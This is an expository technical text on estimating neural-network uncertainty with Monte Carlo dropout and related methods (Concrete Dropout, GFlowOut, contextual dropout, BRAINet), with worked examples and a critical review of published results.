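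$$\text{mutual information}=\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{predictive entropy}}-\underbrace{\frac1T\sum_t H(p_t)}_{\text{expected entropy}}.$$

These are the sample versions of the epistemic, total and aleatoric terms in the Bayesian decomposition. Another option is the variance of one class's probability across passes, $\frac1T\sum_t(p_{t,k}-\bar p_k)^2$. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses this variance as its epistemic score when telling real astronomical detections from artefacts.

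In a two-class example, every pass gives input A the probabilities (0.5, 0.5). For input B, the passes alternate between (0.95, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.95).

| | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean prediction | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Predictive entropy | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Expected entropy | 0.693 | 0.199 |
| Mutual information | 0 | 0.495 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.203 |

Every sub-network gives input A a probability of 0.5 for each of two classes. For input B, every sub-network is nearly certain, but half choose one class and half choose the other. The mean probability of each class is 0.5 for both inputs, so predictive entropy cannot distinguish them. The variation ratio, which *Deep Ensemble Bayesian Active Learning* (2018) defines as one minus the highest mean probability, is also 0.5 for both.

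The best score depends on its purpose. Predictive entropy is the natural choice if a hospital wants to send doubtful scans to a radiologist, because A and B are equally doubtful. If the hospital wants to decide which scans to label for further training, B is the better candidate. *Automatic Identification of Crystal Structures and Interfaces via Artificial-Intelligence-based Electron Microscopy* (2023) explains mutual information as what one would learn about the network's parameters from the true label. A label for B would count against half of the sub-networks, while a label for A would not favour any of them over another. Depeweg, Hernandez-Lobato and colleagues split uncertainty into epistemic and aleatoric parts to pick informative training points in this way in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2018).

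Variance and mutual information usually rise together, but not in proportion. If the passes alternate between probabilities of 0.45 and 0.55, the variance is 0.0025 and the mutual information is 0.005. If they alternate between 0.001 and 0.101, the variance is the same, but the mutual information is 0.034, because the odds change far more.

In regression, each pass gives a number $\hat y_t$, and the variance of these numbers measures only the disagreement between sub-networks. An interval that should contain 95% of actual outcomes must also allow for the noise variance $\sigma^2$:

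$$\text{total variance}=\sigma^2+\frac1T\sum_t(\hat y_t-\bar y)^2.$$

### How many passes

*Multi-level Monte Carlo Dropout for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) treats the passes as independent draws of masks with the learned weights held fixed, so ordinary sampling theory applies. If predictions have standard deviation $s$ across passes, the mean of $T$ predictions has a typical error of $s/\sqrt T$, so halving the error takes four times as many passes. For roughly normal predictions, the estimated standard deviation has a typical relative error of $1/\sqrt{2(T-1)}$, which is 24% with 10 passes and 7% with 100.

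*Sampling-free Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Using Approximated Variance Propagation* (2019) measured these errors on Boston Housing, a small dataset of house prices, by treating the result of 10,000 passes as exact. It compared sampling with a formula that approximates the mean and standard deviation directly. Sampling gave a more accurate mean than the formula beyond about 100 passes, but its standard deviation was still less accurate at 500 passes.

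With few passes, mutual information is also underestimated on average. Suppose each pass on input B picks one of its two predictions at random. With two passes, the predictions match half the time, giving an estimate of zero, so the average estimate is 0.247, half the true value. With ten passes, the average is about 0.45. The shortfall is roughly proportional to the mutual information, so it has little effect on how inputs are ranked but can change which ones exceed a fixed threshold.

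Tests suggest that finding errors takes fewer passes than estimating the exact spread. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) varied the number of passes for a network that labels the regions of an image. The AUROC for error detection (the chance that a wrong prediction gets a higher uncertainty than a correct one) rose from 0.811 with 5 passes to 0.836 with 10, then barely changed (0.832 with 20 and 0.838 with 30). ECE stayed between 0.042 and 0.045, while the running time grew from 0.24 to 1.42 seconds. Six runs on altered copies of the image (test-time augmentation) reached an AUROC of 0.881 in 0.86 seconds, so extra dropout passes were a poor use of computing time in this test.

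In *Visual Analysis of Prediction Uncertainty in Neural Networks for Deep Image Synthesis* (2024), the estimated uncertainty levelled off only at about 100 passes. The benchmark in *probly* (2026) also uses 100 passes, with a drop rate of 0.5.

The total computation grows in proportion to the number of passes, even when they run in parallel. *Sampling Parallelism for Fast and Efficient Bayesian Learning* (2026) notes that the slowdown matters most for large models. If all the dropout layers are near the output, the earlier layers give the same result on every pass and need to run only once.

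### The drop rate sets the spread

More passes give a better estimate of the spread that dropout produces, but this spread may itself be the wrong size. Verdoja and Kyrki (2021), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, work it out for a very simple network, which adds up $K$ units that all have the same weight. Dropout keeps each unit with probability $p$. If training minimises the squared error on targets with mean $\bar y$, the output ends up with variance

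$$\mathrm{Var}=\frac{Kp(1-p)\,\bar y^2}{(Kp-p+1)^2}.$$

With 500 units and a mean target of 10, the variance is 0.050 at a drop rate of 0.2 and 0.199 at 0.5. The formula includes neither the number of training examples nor their noise. When Verdoja and Kyrki trained such networks at a drop rate of 0.2, increasing the standard deviation of the targets from 1 to 10 raised the measured variance only from 0.058 to 0.076. They attribute the departures from theory to sampling noise, but with a million passes, the sampling error from the masks would be tiny. The units' weights had probably not converged to exactly the same value.

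At a fixed drop rate, a wider network of this kind has less spread. With 5,000 units and a rate of 0.5, the variance falls to 0.020. The variance also grows with the square of the target. Verdoja and Kyrki likewise found that larger, non-linear networks trained on noise-free data had more spread wherever the function had a larger value. In another test, the correct answer was constant apart from noise. When the network's last layer had a bias term, training set all the weights to zero and the bias to that constant, so the spread vanished. Without the bias term, the spread was constant and depended on the drop rate.

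In *Characterizing Monte Carlo Dropout to Quantify Uncertainty in Trained Neural Networks*, Luna, Luna and Figueiredo trained a network on Californian house prices with a drop rate of 0.5, then made predictions with it at rates from 0.1 to 0.9. For a house worth \$178,000, 100 passes at a rate of 0.1 gave a mean of \$111,000 and a standard deviation of \$9,550. At 0.5 the figures were \$158,000 and \$33,300, and at 0.8 they were \$214,000 and \$120,000. The 95% interval at 0.8 contained the true price, but it ran from about −\$21,000 to \$449,000, which is too wide to be useful to a buyer.

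On the test set, the intervals contained the true price more often as the rate rose. The mean prediction had the lowest error at rates between 0.4 and 0.6, around the training rate to which the weights had adapted. Luna and colleagues built their intervals from the spread alone, without the noise variance, so even intervals based on a perfect measure of epistemic uncertainty would have covered fewer than 95% of prices. A rate chosen to reach 95% coverage would therefore compensate for the missing noise term.

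### More data need not reduce the spread

Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer prove in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that duplicating a training set any number of times leaves dropout's distribution unchanged. Training minimises the average loss over examples and masks, plus a penalty on the weights. Duplicates do not change the average, so the best weights stay the same, and the developer has fixed the drop rate in advance. A Bayesian posterior narrows because each copy counts as new evidence. For example, if one estimates a mean using a very broad prior and measurements with a noise standard deviation of 1, the posterior standard deviation is 0.1 after 100 measurements and 0.01 after 10,000.

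Osband and colleagues admit that the result is somewhat contrived, since nobody collects exact copies. The result also assumes a fixed weight penalty, whereas the variational derivation of MC dropout divides the penalty by the number of examples. This correction doesn't help in Verdoja and Kyrki's simple network, where a smaller penalty allows a larger weight and therefore more spread. The spread can still shrink if training on new examples leads to weights that make the sub-networks agree, but the method doesn't guarantee this.

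### Learning the rate with Concrete Dropout

Developers can try several drop rates and keep the one that gives the best likelihood on held-out data, but they have to retrain the network for each rate. In *Concrete Dropout*, Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) instead learn a rate $r$ for each layer by gradient descent, together with the weights.

The divergence from the prior contains a term that depends only on the drop rate. Ordinary dropout can ignore this term because the rate is fixed, but it has to go back in when the rate can change. For one layer with $K$ input units and weight matrix $M$, the objective becomes

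$$\frac1N\sum_i-\log p(y_i\mid x_i,\hat W_i)+\frac1N\left[\frac{(1-r)\,l^2}{2}\|M\|^2-K\,H(r)\right],$$

where $H(r)=-r\log r-(1-r)\log(1-r)$. This entropy is highest at $r=0.5$, so the last term pulls the rate towards 0.5. The first term usually pulls it towards zero, because missing units make the training data harder to fit. Suppose a layer has 1,000 input units. With 10,000 examples, raising $r$ from 0.1 to 0.5 improves the entropy term by 0.037 per example. With a million examples, the improvement is only 0.00037, and even a small loss of fit outweighs it. The rate therefore tends to fall as data accumulate and to be higher in larger networks.

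Gradient descent can't adjust $r$ directly, because each mask entry jumps between 0 and 1. Concrete Dropout replaces the jump with a steep but smooth curve:

$$d=\text{sigmoid}\left(\frac1t\left[\log\frac{r}{1-r}+\log\frac{u}{1-u}\right]\right).$$

Here $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1, $t$ is a small constant such as 0.1, and the layer multiplies the unit's output by $1-d$. With $r=0.2$, a draw of $u=0.5$ gives $d\approx0.000001$, which keeps almost all of the output. A draw of 0.9 gives $d=0.9997$, which removes almost all of it. The switch from keeping to dropping happens around $u=0.8$, so the layer drops the unit in about 20% of passes, and a small change in $r$ now has a measurable effect on the loss.

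Gal and colleagues tested the method on points scattered around a straight line. With 10 points, the learned dropout rates were close to 0.5 in every layer. With 10,000 points, they were between 0.2 and 0.4, and the passes disagreed less. On street scenes, where a network labelled every pixel, the learned rates improved calibration and gave an average overlap with the true regions of 67.4%, compared with 67.2% for a hand-tuned rate and 65.8% without dropout.

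The gains were smaller elsewhere. On handwritten digits, Concrete Dropout's 98.6% accuracy only matched that of hand-tuned dropout. On nine regression datasets, Gal and colleagues ranked four methods by test log-likelihood. Concrete Dropout's average rank was 3.56, which improved to 2.44 after they refitted the noise level. Hand-tuned dropout averaged 2.56 and a deep Gaussian process 1.44. Concrete Dropout's main advantage is therefore that it avoids a search over dropout rates. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) adopted it for this reason, with 50 passes per prediction.

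In *Deep Insights*, a chapter of his doctoral thesis, Gal proves that for linear regression the best drop rate goes to zero with unlimited data. The distribution then shrinks to a single point, as a posterior should. With limited data, optimising the objective can give a poor drop rate. Gal trained networks with four layers of 1,024 units on a small regression problem, under three assumptions about the noise. For two of them, the rates with the best evidence lower bound also gave the best predictions on test data. For the third, the bound was better at a rate of 0.5 than without dropout, although the predictions were better without dropout. The disagreement disappeared when he used 50 million training points. This supports one of his explanations, that the prior can dominate when there are few data for the size of the network, as is often the case with over-parameterised networks.

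Osband and colleagues accept that learning the rate improves the approximation in the long run, but note that it gives no guarantee about the remaining error. All inputs also share the same rate in each layer, so changing it makes the spread larger or smaller overall but does not directly increase the spread on unfamiliar inputs relative to familiar ones.

### Distance from the true posterior

Le Folgoc and colleagues could compute the exact posterior in their ten-weight regression, so they measured its divergence from several approximations. The divergence was between 0.8 and 4.2 for various normal distributions and infinite for MC dropout. A deep ensemble would have an infinite divergence too, so the infinite value, like the zero probability for the true function, is a poor measure of how good the predictions are.

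They also offer a more informative interpretation, in which MC dropout is a different Bayesian model where every weight has an on/off switch with a fixed prior probability. Training finds one good setting of the weights, but at prediction time the switches are drawn from their prior, as if the data had no bearing on them. Osband and colleagues identified the same weakness. Whether it matters in practice depends on how the resulting predictions compare with those of better approximations.

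### Regression tests with a gap in the data

Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, compared Monte Carlo dropout with two Bayesian benchmarks. The first was a Gaussian process, which puts a prior directly on functions. Its kernel specifies how similar the outputs for two inputs should be, and with the kernel they used, uncertainty is wide for inputs unlike the training inputs. The second was a Bayesian neural network whose weights they sampled with a slow but accurate method.

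They generated data from a sine wave added to a random quadratic curve, for inputs between −1.3 and 1.3, and left out training points between −0.5 and 0.5. They used 15, 50 or 150 training points and noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 or 0.2. The dropout network had two hidden layers of 32 units and a drop rate of 0.15. A good method should give higher uncertainty in the gap and beyond the ends of the data.

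Both benchmarks were more uncertain away from the training data, but the dropout network's band had nearly the same width everywhere and was sometimes narrower away from the data than among them. A two-dimensional test gave the same result. Djupskås and colleagues left a circular hole in the training data and put rapid oscillations there that no method could have predicted. The Gaussian process had a large variance inside the hole, while dropout made large errors there with the same variance as elsewhere.

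Four dropout networks trained from different random seeds had mean squared errors between 0.14 and 0.33, but all four had the same flat band. When Djupskås and colleagues combined networks from different seeds, the band widened in the gap and outside the data, much as it did for the benchmarks. Predictions from separate training runs differed where data were missing, and changing the dropout masks within one run did not reproduce those differences. This fits Wilson and Izmailov's argument for training networks separately.

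The tests cover only small networks with one fixed drop rate, and Djupskås and colleagues say that rejecting the method would take more experiments. In Gal and Ghahramani's earlier carbon dioxide test, dropout's band did widen outside the training period, but according to Verdoja and Kyrki's analysis, a band can also widen simply because the predicted values become large. The benchmarks also depend on modelling choices, and *Deep Insights* points out that a Gaussian process becomes uncertain far from the data only if its kernel encodes that assumption. Still, under almost any reasonable prior, a method that is at least as certain in a gap as among its training points is a poor guide to where data are missing.

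### Classifiers far from their training data

Liu, Pagliardini and colleagues (2021), in *The Peril of Popular Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, ran similar tests on classifiers. They placed 200 points of one class around (2, 2) and 200 of the other around (−2, −2). The Gaussian process was uncertain everywhere far from both clusters, but MC dropout was uncertain only near the boundary between them, even after a search over drop rates, layer sizes and penalties.

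They then trained classifiers on handwritten zeros and ones and made artificial images by combining a one, $x^1$, and a zero, $x^0$, as $t\,x^1+(1-t)\,x^0$. All the methods were uncertain about an even mixture. Only the Gaussian process was also uncertain when $t$ was below 0 or above 1, which gives distorted images outside the range between the two digits.

MC dropout did better on real digits it was not trained on. Its average entropy was between 0.33 and 0.50 for the digits two to nine, compared with 0.04 for zeros and 0.02 for ones. Liu and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and tested it on photographs from CIFAR-100, which has different classes. Averaging 20 dropout passes reduced its confidence somewhat, but it still labelled many of the photographs confidently. Mutual information would not have flagged those photographs either, because it cannot exceed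 the predictive entropy, which is low when the mean prediction is confident.

Bayesian neural networks also failed the two-cluster and distorted-digit tests, even with a sampling method that should be more accurate than dropout, so the failure is not specific to dropout. Suppose two of the classifiers compute the score $a(x+y)$ for a point $(x,y)$, with $a=1$ in one and $a=2$ in the other. At (10, 10) their scores are 20 and 40, but both give a probability indistinguishable from 1. The disagreement therefore disappears when the classifiers turn scores into probabilities, though it would remain visible in regression.

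It is debatable whether confidence at (10, 10) is a mistake. The nearer class is a sensible answer if the point must belong to one of the two, but the confidence is unjustified if the point could be something new.

### Wrong values, useful rankings

Defenders of MC dropout can reply that many uses need only a ranking. A hospital that can review only 5% of its scans needs to know which 5% are the most doubtful, and multiplying every score by ten would not change the selection. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) found that dropout's mutual information fell within a narrow range, and suggested that it might be good enough for picking the highest-scoring input but not for uses that need accurate values. In *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, dropout also ranked errors fairly well on familiar kinds of data, with an AUROC of about 0.84.

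This is a good reply to the complaint that the spread is too large or too small overall, which a correction fitted on held-out data can also fix, but it doesn't address the flat bands that Djupskås and colleagues found. If the spread is the same in a gap as among the training points, or mainly follows the size of the prediction, the ranking itself is wrong and no single multiplier will fix it.

### Checks to run before relying on the scores

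Most of these tests have a version that a developer can run on real data:

1. Run one input twice with dropout on. The outputs should differ. Keep the other layers in their normal prediction mode, or randomness from batch normalisation may get into the score.
2. Compute all the scores twice with fresh masks, and add passes until both sets select nearly the same cases for review. *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis* (2026), a study of brain tumour classification, tried 10 to 100 passes at drop rates from 0.2 to 0.6 and looked for the point where average uncertainty stopped changing much. Averages settle sooner than the scores of individual patients, so comparing the scores case by case is safer.
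3. Retrain without part of the data, such as one age group, and compare the spread for that group with the spread for the rest. If the group is unusual and the spread is no larger, the score probably misses gaps.
4. Train on a quarter of the data and then on all of it. The spread on the same test inputs should fall.
5. In regression, plot the spread against the predicted value. If it merely follows the prediction, it adds little information about errors. For intervals, include the noise variance and report the width as well as the coverage.
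6. Compare the score with the ordinary confidence from one pass without dropout. If it finds no more of the errors on held-out data, the extra passes are not worth their cost.
7. Train a second network from another random seed. If the two mean predictions often differ by several times the dropout standard deviation, the spread is too small.

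## Rewarding sub-networks during training

Even a well-tuned drop rate doesn't favour good masks over bad ones. Ordinary dropout and Concrete Dropout draw each entry of a mask independently, however well or badly the resulting sub-network predicts. Other methods use a reward to make some sub-networks more likely than others, or add a term to the training loss that ties the sub-networks' disagreement to the network's errors. Whether this improves the uncertainty depends on what earns the reward. (Some pruning methods use rewards too, but to choose which weights to delete for good.)

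### Building a mask layer by layer

*GFlowOut* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2023) learns the distribution over masks with a generative flow network, or GFlowNet. A GFlowNet builds an object in steps and learns to produce each finished object with probability proportional to its reward, whereas most reinforcement learning looks for the single best one. Proportional sampling suits masks because very different masks may explain the same data equally well.

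Independent draws represent such a distribution badly. Suppose a network predicts well with exactly one of two units in different layers, but badly with both or neither. If dropout keeps each unit with probability 0.5, half the masks are bad. A sampler that draws the second mask entry based on the first can avoid all the bad masks.

For a training image $x$ with label $y$, GFlowOut works as follows:

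1. Compute the layer's activations.
2. Feed the activations, the label and the masks of all earlier layers into a small extra network, which outputs a probability for each unit.
3. Draw the layer's mask from these probabilities and multiply the activations by it.
4. Go on to the next layer, until every layer with dropout has a mask.
5. Compute the reward of the complete mask $z$:

$$R(z)=p(y\mid x,z)\,p(z\mid x).$$

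The first factor is the probability that the sub-network assigns to the correct label, and the second is the prior probability of the mask for this image. The reward therefore measures fit to the label and has no term for low uncertainty, agreement between passes or calibration.

By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of a mask is $R(z)/Z$, where $Z=\sum_z R(z)$. A network with 100 units has $2^{100}$ masks, so nobody can compute this sum directly. GFlowOut learns an estimate $\hat Z$ together with the sampler $q$ by minimising the trajectory balance loss:

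$$\mathcal L_{TB}=\left(\log\frac{\hat Z\,\prod_l q(z_l\mid z_1,\dots,z_{l-1},x,y)}{R(z)}\right)^2.$$

The product is the probability of drawing this mask layer by layer. The loss can be zero for every mask only if each mask has probability $R(z)/\hat Z$. Because probabilities sum to 1, $\hat Z$ must then equal $Z$.

Suppose there are only four masks, each with a prior probability of 1/4:

| Mask | Probability given to the correct label | Reward | Target probability |
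|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.2 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.1 |

The rewards add up to $Z=0.5$, and dividing each reward by 0.5 gives the target. If the sampler starts with equal probabilities and $\hat Z$ is already correct, the loss is $(\log\frac{0.5\times0.25}{0.2})^2=0.22$ for mask A and 0.84 for mask D. Reducing these losses makes A more likely and D less likely. When the sampler matches the target, the average probability of the correct label is 0.6 instead of 0.5, and D is still sampled one time in ten.

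A sampler can only learn about masks it draws, so during training Liu and colleagues draw from a flattened version of $q$ and replace each layer's mask with a random one 10% of the time.

### Training with labels and predicting without them

The sampler $q$ needs the label, which is unknown at prediction time, so GFlowOut trains a second sampler, $p(z\mid x)$, to approximate $q$ from the image alone. At prediction time, it draws 20 masks from $p(z\mid x)$ and averages the predictions. $p(z\mid x)$ is also the prior in the reward.

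This affects ambiguous and clear images differently. Suppose an image fits two labels equally well, and the four masks give one of them probabilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The targets for that label are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The label-free sampler can only learn the average of the two labels' targets, which is 0.25 for every mask, so the reward achieves nothing for this image.

If the label is always the same, the label-free sampler can learn the target of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. This becomes the new prior, and the next target is 0.53, 0.30, 0.13 and 0.03. If the network's weights were held fixed, repeating the process would eventually put all the probability on mask A, and every pass would give the same prediction. Real training need not go that far, because the weights also change, all images share one sampler, and Liu and colleagues stop training when validation performance stops improving.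 Still, rewarding the sampler for fitting the label does not encourage it to keep masks that give different predictions.

Liu and colleagues checked that the masks were diverse by comparing the average masks of different images, but this does not show how much the masks for a single image vary. They also report a correlation of at least 0.4 between a mask's probability and its reward. If probability were exactly proportional to reward, the correlation for one image would be 1, so the sampler seems to learn the posterior only roughly.

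They also tested a variant, ID-GFlowOut, that uses one distribution of masks for all inputs. Its prior is a fixed drop rate of 0.5, and its log-reward is $N\log p(y\mid x,z)+\log p(z)$, where $N$ is the number of training examples. With 50,000 examples, if one mask's log-likelihood is 0.001 higher per example than another's, its reward is $e^{50}$ times as large. The target distribution therefore narrows as data accumulate, as a posterior over weights would.

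### GFlowOut's results

Liu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and a small fully connected network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They then rotated the test images by random angles. They also measured how well the uncertainty score separated the CIFAR test images from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10, rotated | CIFAR-100, rotated | MNIST accuracy | MNIST, rotated | SVHN AUROC, trained on CIFAR-10 | SVHN AUROC, trained on CIFAR-100 |
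|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random dropout | 91.47% | 27.04% | 15.70% | 87.38% | 43.96% | 0.882 | 0.783 |
| Concrete Dropout | 90.13% | 30.68% | 16.43% | 97.36% | 66.10% | 0.909 | 0.795 |
| Contextual dropout | 90.12% | 29.11% | 15.93% | 98.15% | 66.20% | 0.915 | 0.812 |
| ID-GFlowOut | 91.85% | 30.57% | 16.29% | 97.05% | 70.19% | 0.781 | 0.819 |
| GFlowOut | 91.52% | 31.00% | 17.01% | 96.75% | 66.41% | 0.955 | 0.839 |
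| Deep ensemble | – | – | – | – | – | 0.935 | 0.842 |

On rotated CIFAR-10 images, GFlowOut was four points more accurate than random dropout but only 0.3 points more accurate than Concrete Dropout. The accuracies come from nine training runs, but Liu and colleagues don't report how much the runs varied, so the 0.3-point lead could easily be due to chance. ID-GFlowOut did nearly as well without adapting its masks to the image. With artificial snow, frost or noise on the two CIFAR datasets, GFlowOut matched or beat the other dropout methods in five of six comparisons.

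The largest gap in the table, GFlowOut's 22-point lead over random dropout on rotated digits, is weak evidence about the reward because the baseline was probably badly tuned. Random dropout classified only 87.38% of the upright digits correctly, while McClure and Kriegeskorte's fully connected network reached 98.6% with dropout. GFlowOut's lead over Concrete Dropout on the rotated digits was again 0.3 points.

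GFlowOut's best result is in detecting SVHN. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, its AUROC was 0.073 higher than MC dropout's, several times the standard error of the difference. It also scored higher than deep ensembles (0.955 against 0.935), but that lead is only about 1.4 standard errors, based on five training runs, and the ensembles were slightly ahead with CIFAR-100. Matching an ensemble with a single network would still be useful. Training took about twice as long as with random dropout, and about as long as with the other two learned methods.

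The test on hospital data is closer to real use. Liu and colleagues trained a small network to predict whether intensive-care patients would die, based on the drugs they were given in the first 48 hours. They trained it on 4,500 patients from one hospital and tested it on 4,018 from another, of whom 147 died. Their main measure was macro F1, which combines precision and recall into a score for each outcome and averages the two scores. GFlowOut scored 0.536, Concrete Dropout 0.528, contextual dropout 0.521 and random dropout 0.490.

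A program that predicted survival for every patient would also score 0.49, so random dropout had learned almost nothing useful. The lead of 0.008 over Concrete Dropout is tiny, and Liu and colleagues give no error bars. With 147 deaths, the sampling error in the share of deaths detected is about four percentage points. GFlowOut's precision was 0.528. If this is also an average over the two outcomes, fewer than one in ten of the patients it predicted would die actually died. The description of the data is also inconsistent. According to the appendix, the training and validation data had 120,945 entries from all the other hospitals, and the test hospital had 5,544 patients.

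GFlowOut showed no clear gain in answering questions about images. With noise added to the images, a transformer answered 50.33% of questions correctly with GFlowOut and 50.20% with Concrete Dropout. On clean images, it answered 66.12% correctly with GFlowOut and 66.92% with Concrete Dropout. At least one of the figures for clean images must be wrong, because GFlowOut's overall accuracy is 0.54 points below ID-GFlowOut's but at most 0.30 points below it on any of the three types of question.

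### The missing calibration results

Liu and colleagues interpret the SVHN results as evidence of better-calibrated uncertainty, but good detection doesn't imply good calibration, and neither the paper nor its appendix reports a calibration error or a likelihood. It would have been especially informative to report GFlowOut's confidence on rotated CIFAR-10 images, where it was wrong 69% of the time.

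*Enhance Eye Disease Detection using Learnable Probabilistic Discrete Latents in Machine Learning* (Prabhakaran, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) tests GFlowOut in a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer trained to recognise eye diseases in photographs of the retina. On the ODIR dataset, the transformer's accuracy was 81.16% with GFlowOut and 72.52% with random masks. On RFMiD, the gain was much smaller, from 92.0% to 93.1%.

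The shifted data were 1,000 photographs from JSIEC, an eye centre in Shantou. GFlowOut reduced the ECE from 0.105 to 0.064 on data like the training data and from 0.237 to 0.143 on JSIEC. The average entropy on JSIEC rose from 0.37 to 0.50 for models trained on ODIR, so the improvement may simply come from lower confidence.

This is the most direct evidence that GFlowOut improves calibration on a related dataset, but it is weak. Prabhakaran and colleagues compared the learned masks only with random masks, not with Concrete Dropout, an ensemble or temperature scaling. JSIEC has 39 categories, ODIR has eight and RFMiD has 45. Prabhakaran and colleagues do not explain how they matched these labels, although the matching determines which predictions count as correct. GFlowOut's ECE on the shifted data was still more than twice its ECE on familiar data.

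They also tested robustness to noise, but published results only for GFlowOut. Its accuracy on ODIR barely changed, at 80.94%, with one kind of artificial noise and fell to 69.66% with another. Without the same test for random masks, we can't tell from these figures whether the reward helped.

### Drop probabilities that depend on the input

The closest earlier method is *Contextual Dropout* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), which also lets the probabilities vary with the input but has no explicit reward. In a convolutional layer, its module averages each channel (the output of one filter) over the image and passes the averages through two small layers to get one probability per channel. The module then draws the mask from these probabilities.

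The module adds little to the size of the network. A standard layer with 3×3 filters and 512 input and output channels has about 2.4 million weights. If the module first compresses the 512 averages to 64 numbers, it adds about 66,000 weights, an increase of 3%.

Training maximises an evidence lower bound with a separate penalty for each example:

$$\sum_i\Big(\mathbb E_{q(z_i\mid x_i)}\big[\log p(y_i\mid x_i,z_i)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_i\mid x_i)\,\|\,p(z_i)\big)\Big).$$

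In contextual dropout, $q$ never takes the label as input, so the same sampler works in training and prediction. GFlowOut's sampler may be easier to train because it does take the label as input, but GFlowOut then has to transfer what is learned to a second sampler for prediction. GFlowOut also feeds earlier masks directly into the sampler, while in contextual dropout they affect the sampler only through the activations.

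Fan and colleagues point out that the number of penalties in contextual dropout grows with the number of examples, so more data do not narrow the distributions of masks. They conclude that the method represents only aleatoric uncertainty, and suggest adding a distribution over the weights to represent epistemic uncertainty. The same argument seems to apply to GFlowOut, which also draws a separate mask for each image and keeps a single setting of the weights.

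This classification was of little use for predicting the detection results. ID-GFlowOut was the worst method at telling SVHN from CIFAR-10, even though it treats the mask as a parameter shared by all images and so should represent epistemic uncertainty better. Its AUROC was 0.781, compared with 0.915 for contextual dropout and 0.955 for GFlowOut.

### Scoring sub-networks without labels

BRAINet scores sub-networks by how well their structure explains the inputs. In *Modeling Uncertainty by Learning a Hierarchy of Deep Neural Connections*, Rohekar, Novik and colleagues (2019) randomly resample the unlabelled training inputs and test which features are independent of one another. Different resamples can produce different patterns of connections, and each pattern becomes one of two or three alternative branches at a split in the network. The sub-networks share some weights, particularly in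 the deeper layers, while dropout's sub-networks share all of them and an ensemble's members share none.

Each alternative $t$ gets a Bayesian score $r_t$, and at prediction time the network chooses alternatives with probability

$$P(t)=\frac{e^{r_t}}{\sum_{t'}e^{r_{t'}}}.$$

Scores of −100 and −102 give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. During training, every alternative has the same chance, so the scores affect only the predictions.

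The scores and patterns come from the inputs alone, so a sub-network cannot get a high score by memorising labels. On handwritten digits, Rohekar and colleagues found more distinct patterns with small training sets, whose resamples differed more.

To test out-of-distribution detection, the researchers replaced the last layer of a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10. With 15 passes and entropy as the uncertainty measure, BRAINet separated SVHN from CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 0.926, compared with 0.903 for MC dropout and 0.907 for the ordinary network. With mutual information, its lead over MC dropout was larger, at 0.919 to 0.847. A single pass that averaged the branches, weighted by their scores, reached 0.922, so most of the gain did not depend on random sampling.

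BRAINet also had the lowest ECE in all four comparisons on ordinary CIFAR test images. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-100, it reduced the ECE from 0.187 to 0.025. A much simpler method, which averaged weights from several points in training and applied temperature scaling, came close with an ECE of 0.029. The gap was larger on CIFAR-10, where BRAINet had an ECE of 0.009 and the simpler method 0.037. Rohekar and colleagues did not measure calibration on shifted images. Their main ablation weakened the learned structure and showed that the structure helps, but it did not test whether choosing branches by score is better than choosing them at random.

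### Why a reward for certainty produces overconfidence

A reward based only on low entropy can be higher for a wrong sub-network than for a correct one, because entropy doesn't depend on which answer is correct. In a two-class version of the four-mask example, mask A gives the correct label a probability of 0.8 and mask D gives it 0.2. Both predictions have an entropy of 0.50, so A and D would receive the same reward even though D is confidently wrong. D would also receive a higher reward than B, which has an entropy of 0.67 but gives the correct label a probability of 0.6.

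Adding the usual training loss removes the reward for confidently wrong answers in most cases, but the result is still overconfident. Suppose a classifier can't tell the members of a group apart, and 70% of them belong to the first class. If it gives that class probability $p$, the average cross-entropy (the NLL of the labels) plus the entropy of the prediction is

$$-0.7\log p-0.3\log(1-p)+H(p).$$

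Without the last term, the best value is $p=0.7$, which is perfectly calibrated. Adding the term raises the best value to about 0.90. The classifier is still right 70% of the time, so it is overconfident by about 20 percentage points, and its wrong predictions have the same confidence as its correct ones.

Calibration research usually tries to raise entropy instead. In *Multiclass Alignment of Confidence and Certainty for Network Calibration*, Kugathasan and Khan (2023) attribute much of neural networks' overconfidence to the training labels, which give one class probability 1 and so have zero entropy. In a two-class problem, subtracting half the prediction's entropy from the loss would lower the optimal confidence on a memorised example from 1 to 0.90.

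### Losses for certainty when right and doubt when wrong

A better aim is low entropy for correct predictions and high entropy for incorrect ones. This is the stated aim of Shamsi, Asgharnezhad and colleagues (2021), in *An Uncertainty-aware Loss Function for Training Neural Networks with Calibrated Predictions*. They propose two losses for training with MC dropout:

$$\text{cross-entropy}+\text{mean predictive entropy}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\text{cross-entropy}+\text{ECE}.$$

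The entropy loss does not match the aim, because it penalises the entropy of every prediction, right or wrong. Only the cross-entropy term discourages confident errors. The results on "two moons", an artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents, fit this analysis. Adding the entropy term reduced the average entropy of correct predictions from 0.110 to 0.069, but barely changed the average for incorrect predictions, which went from 0.468 to 0.470. The gap between the two therefore widened almost entirely because correct predictions became more certain. Accuracy stayed at 98.3%.

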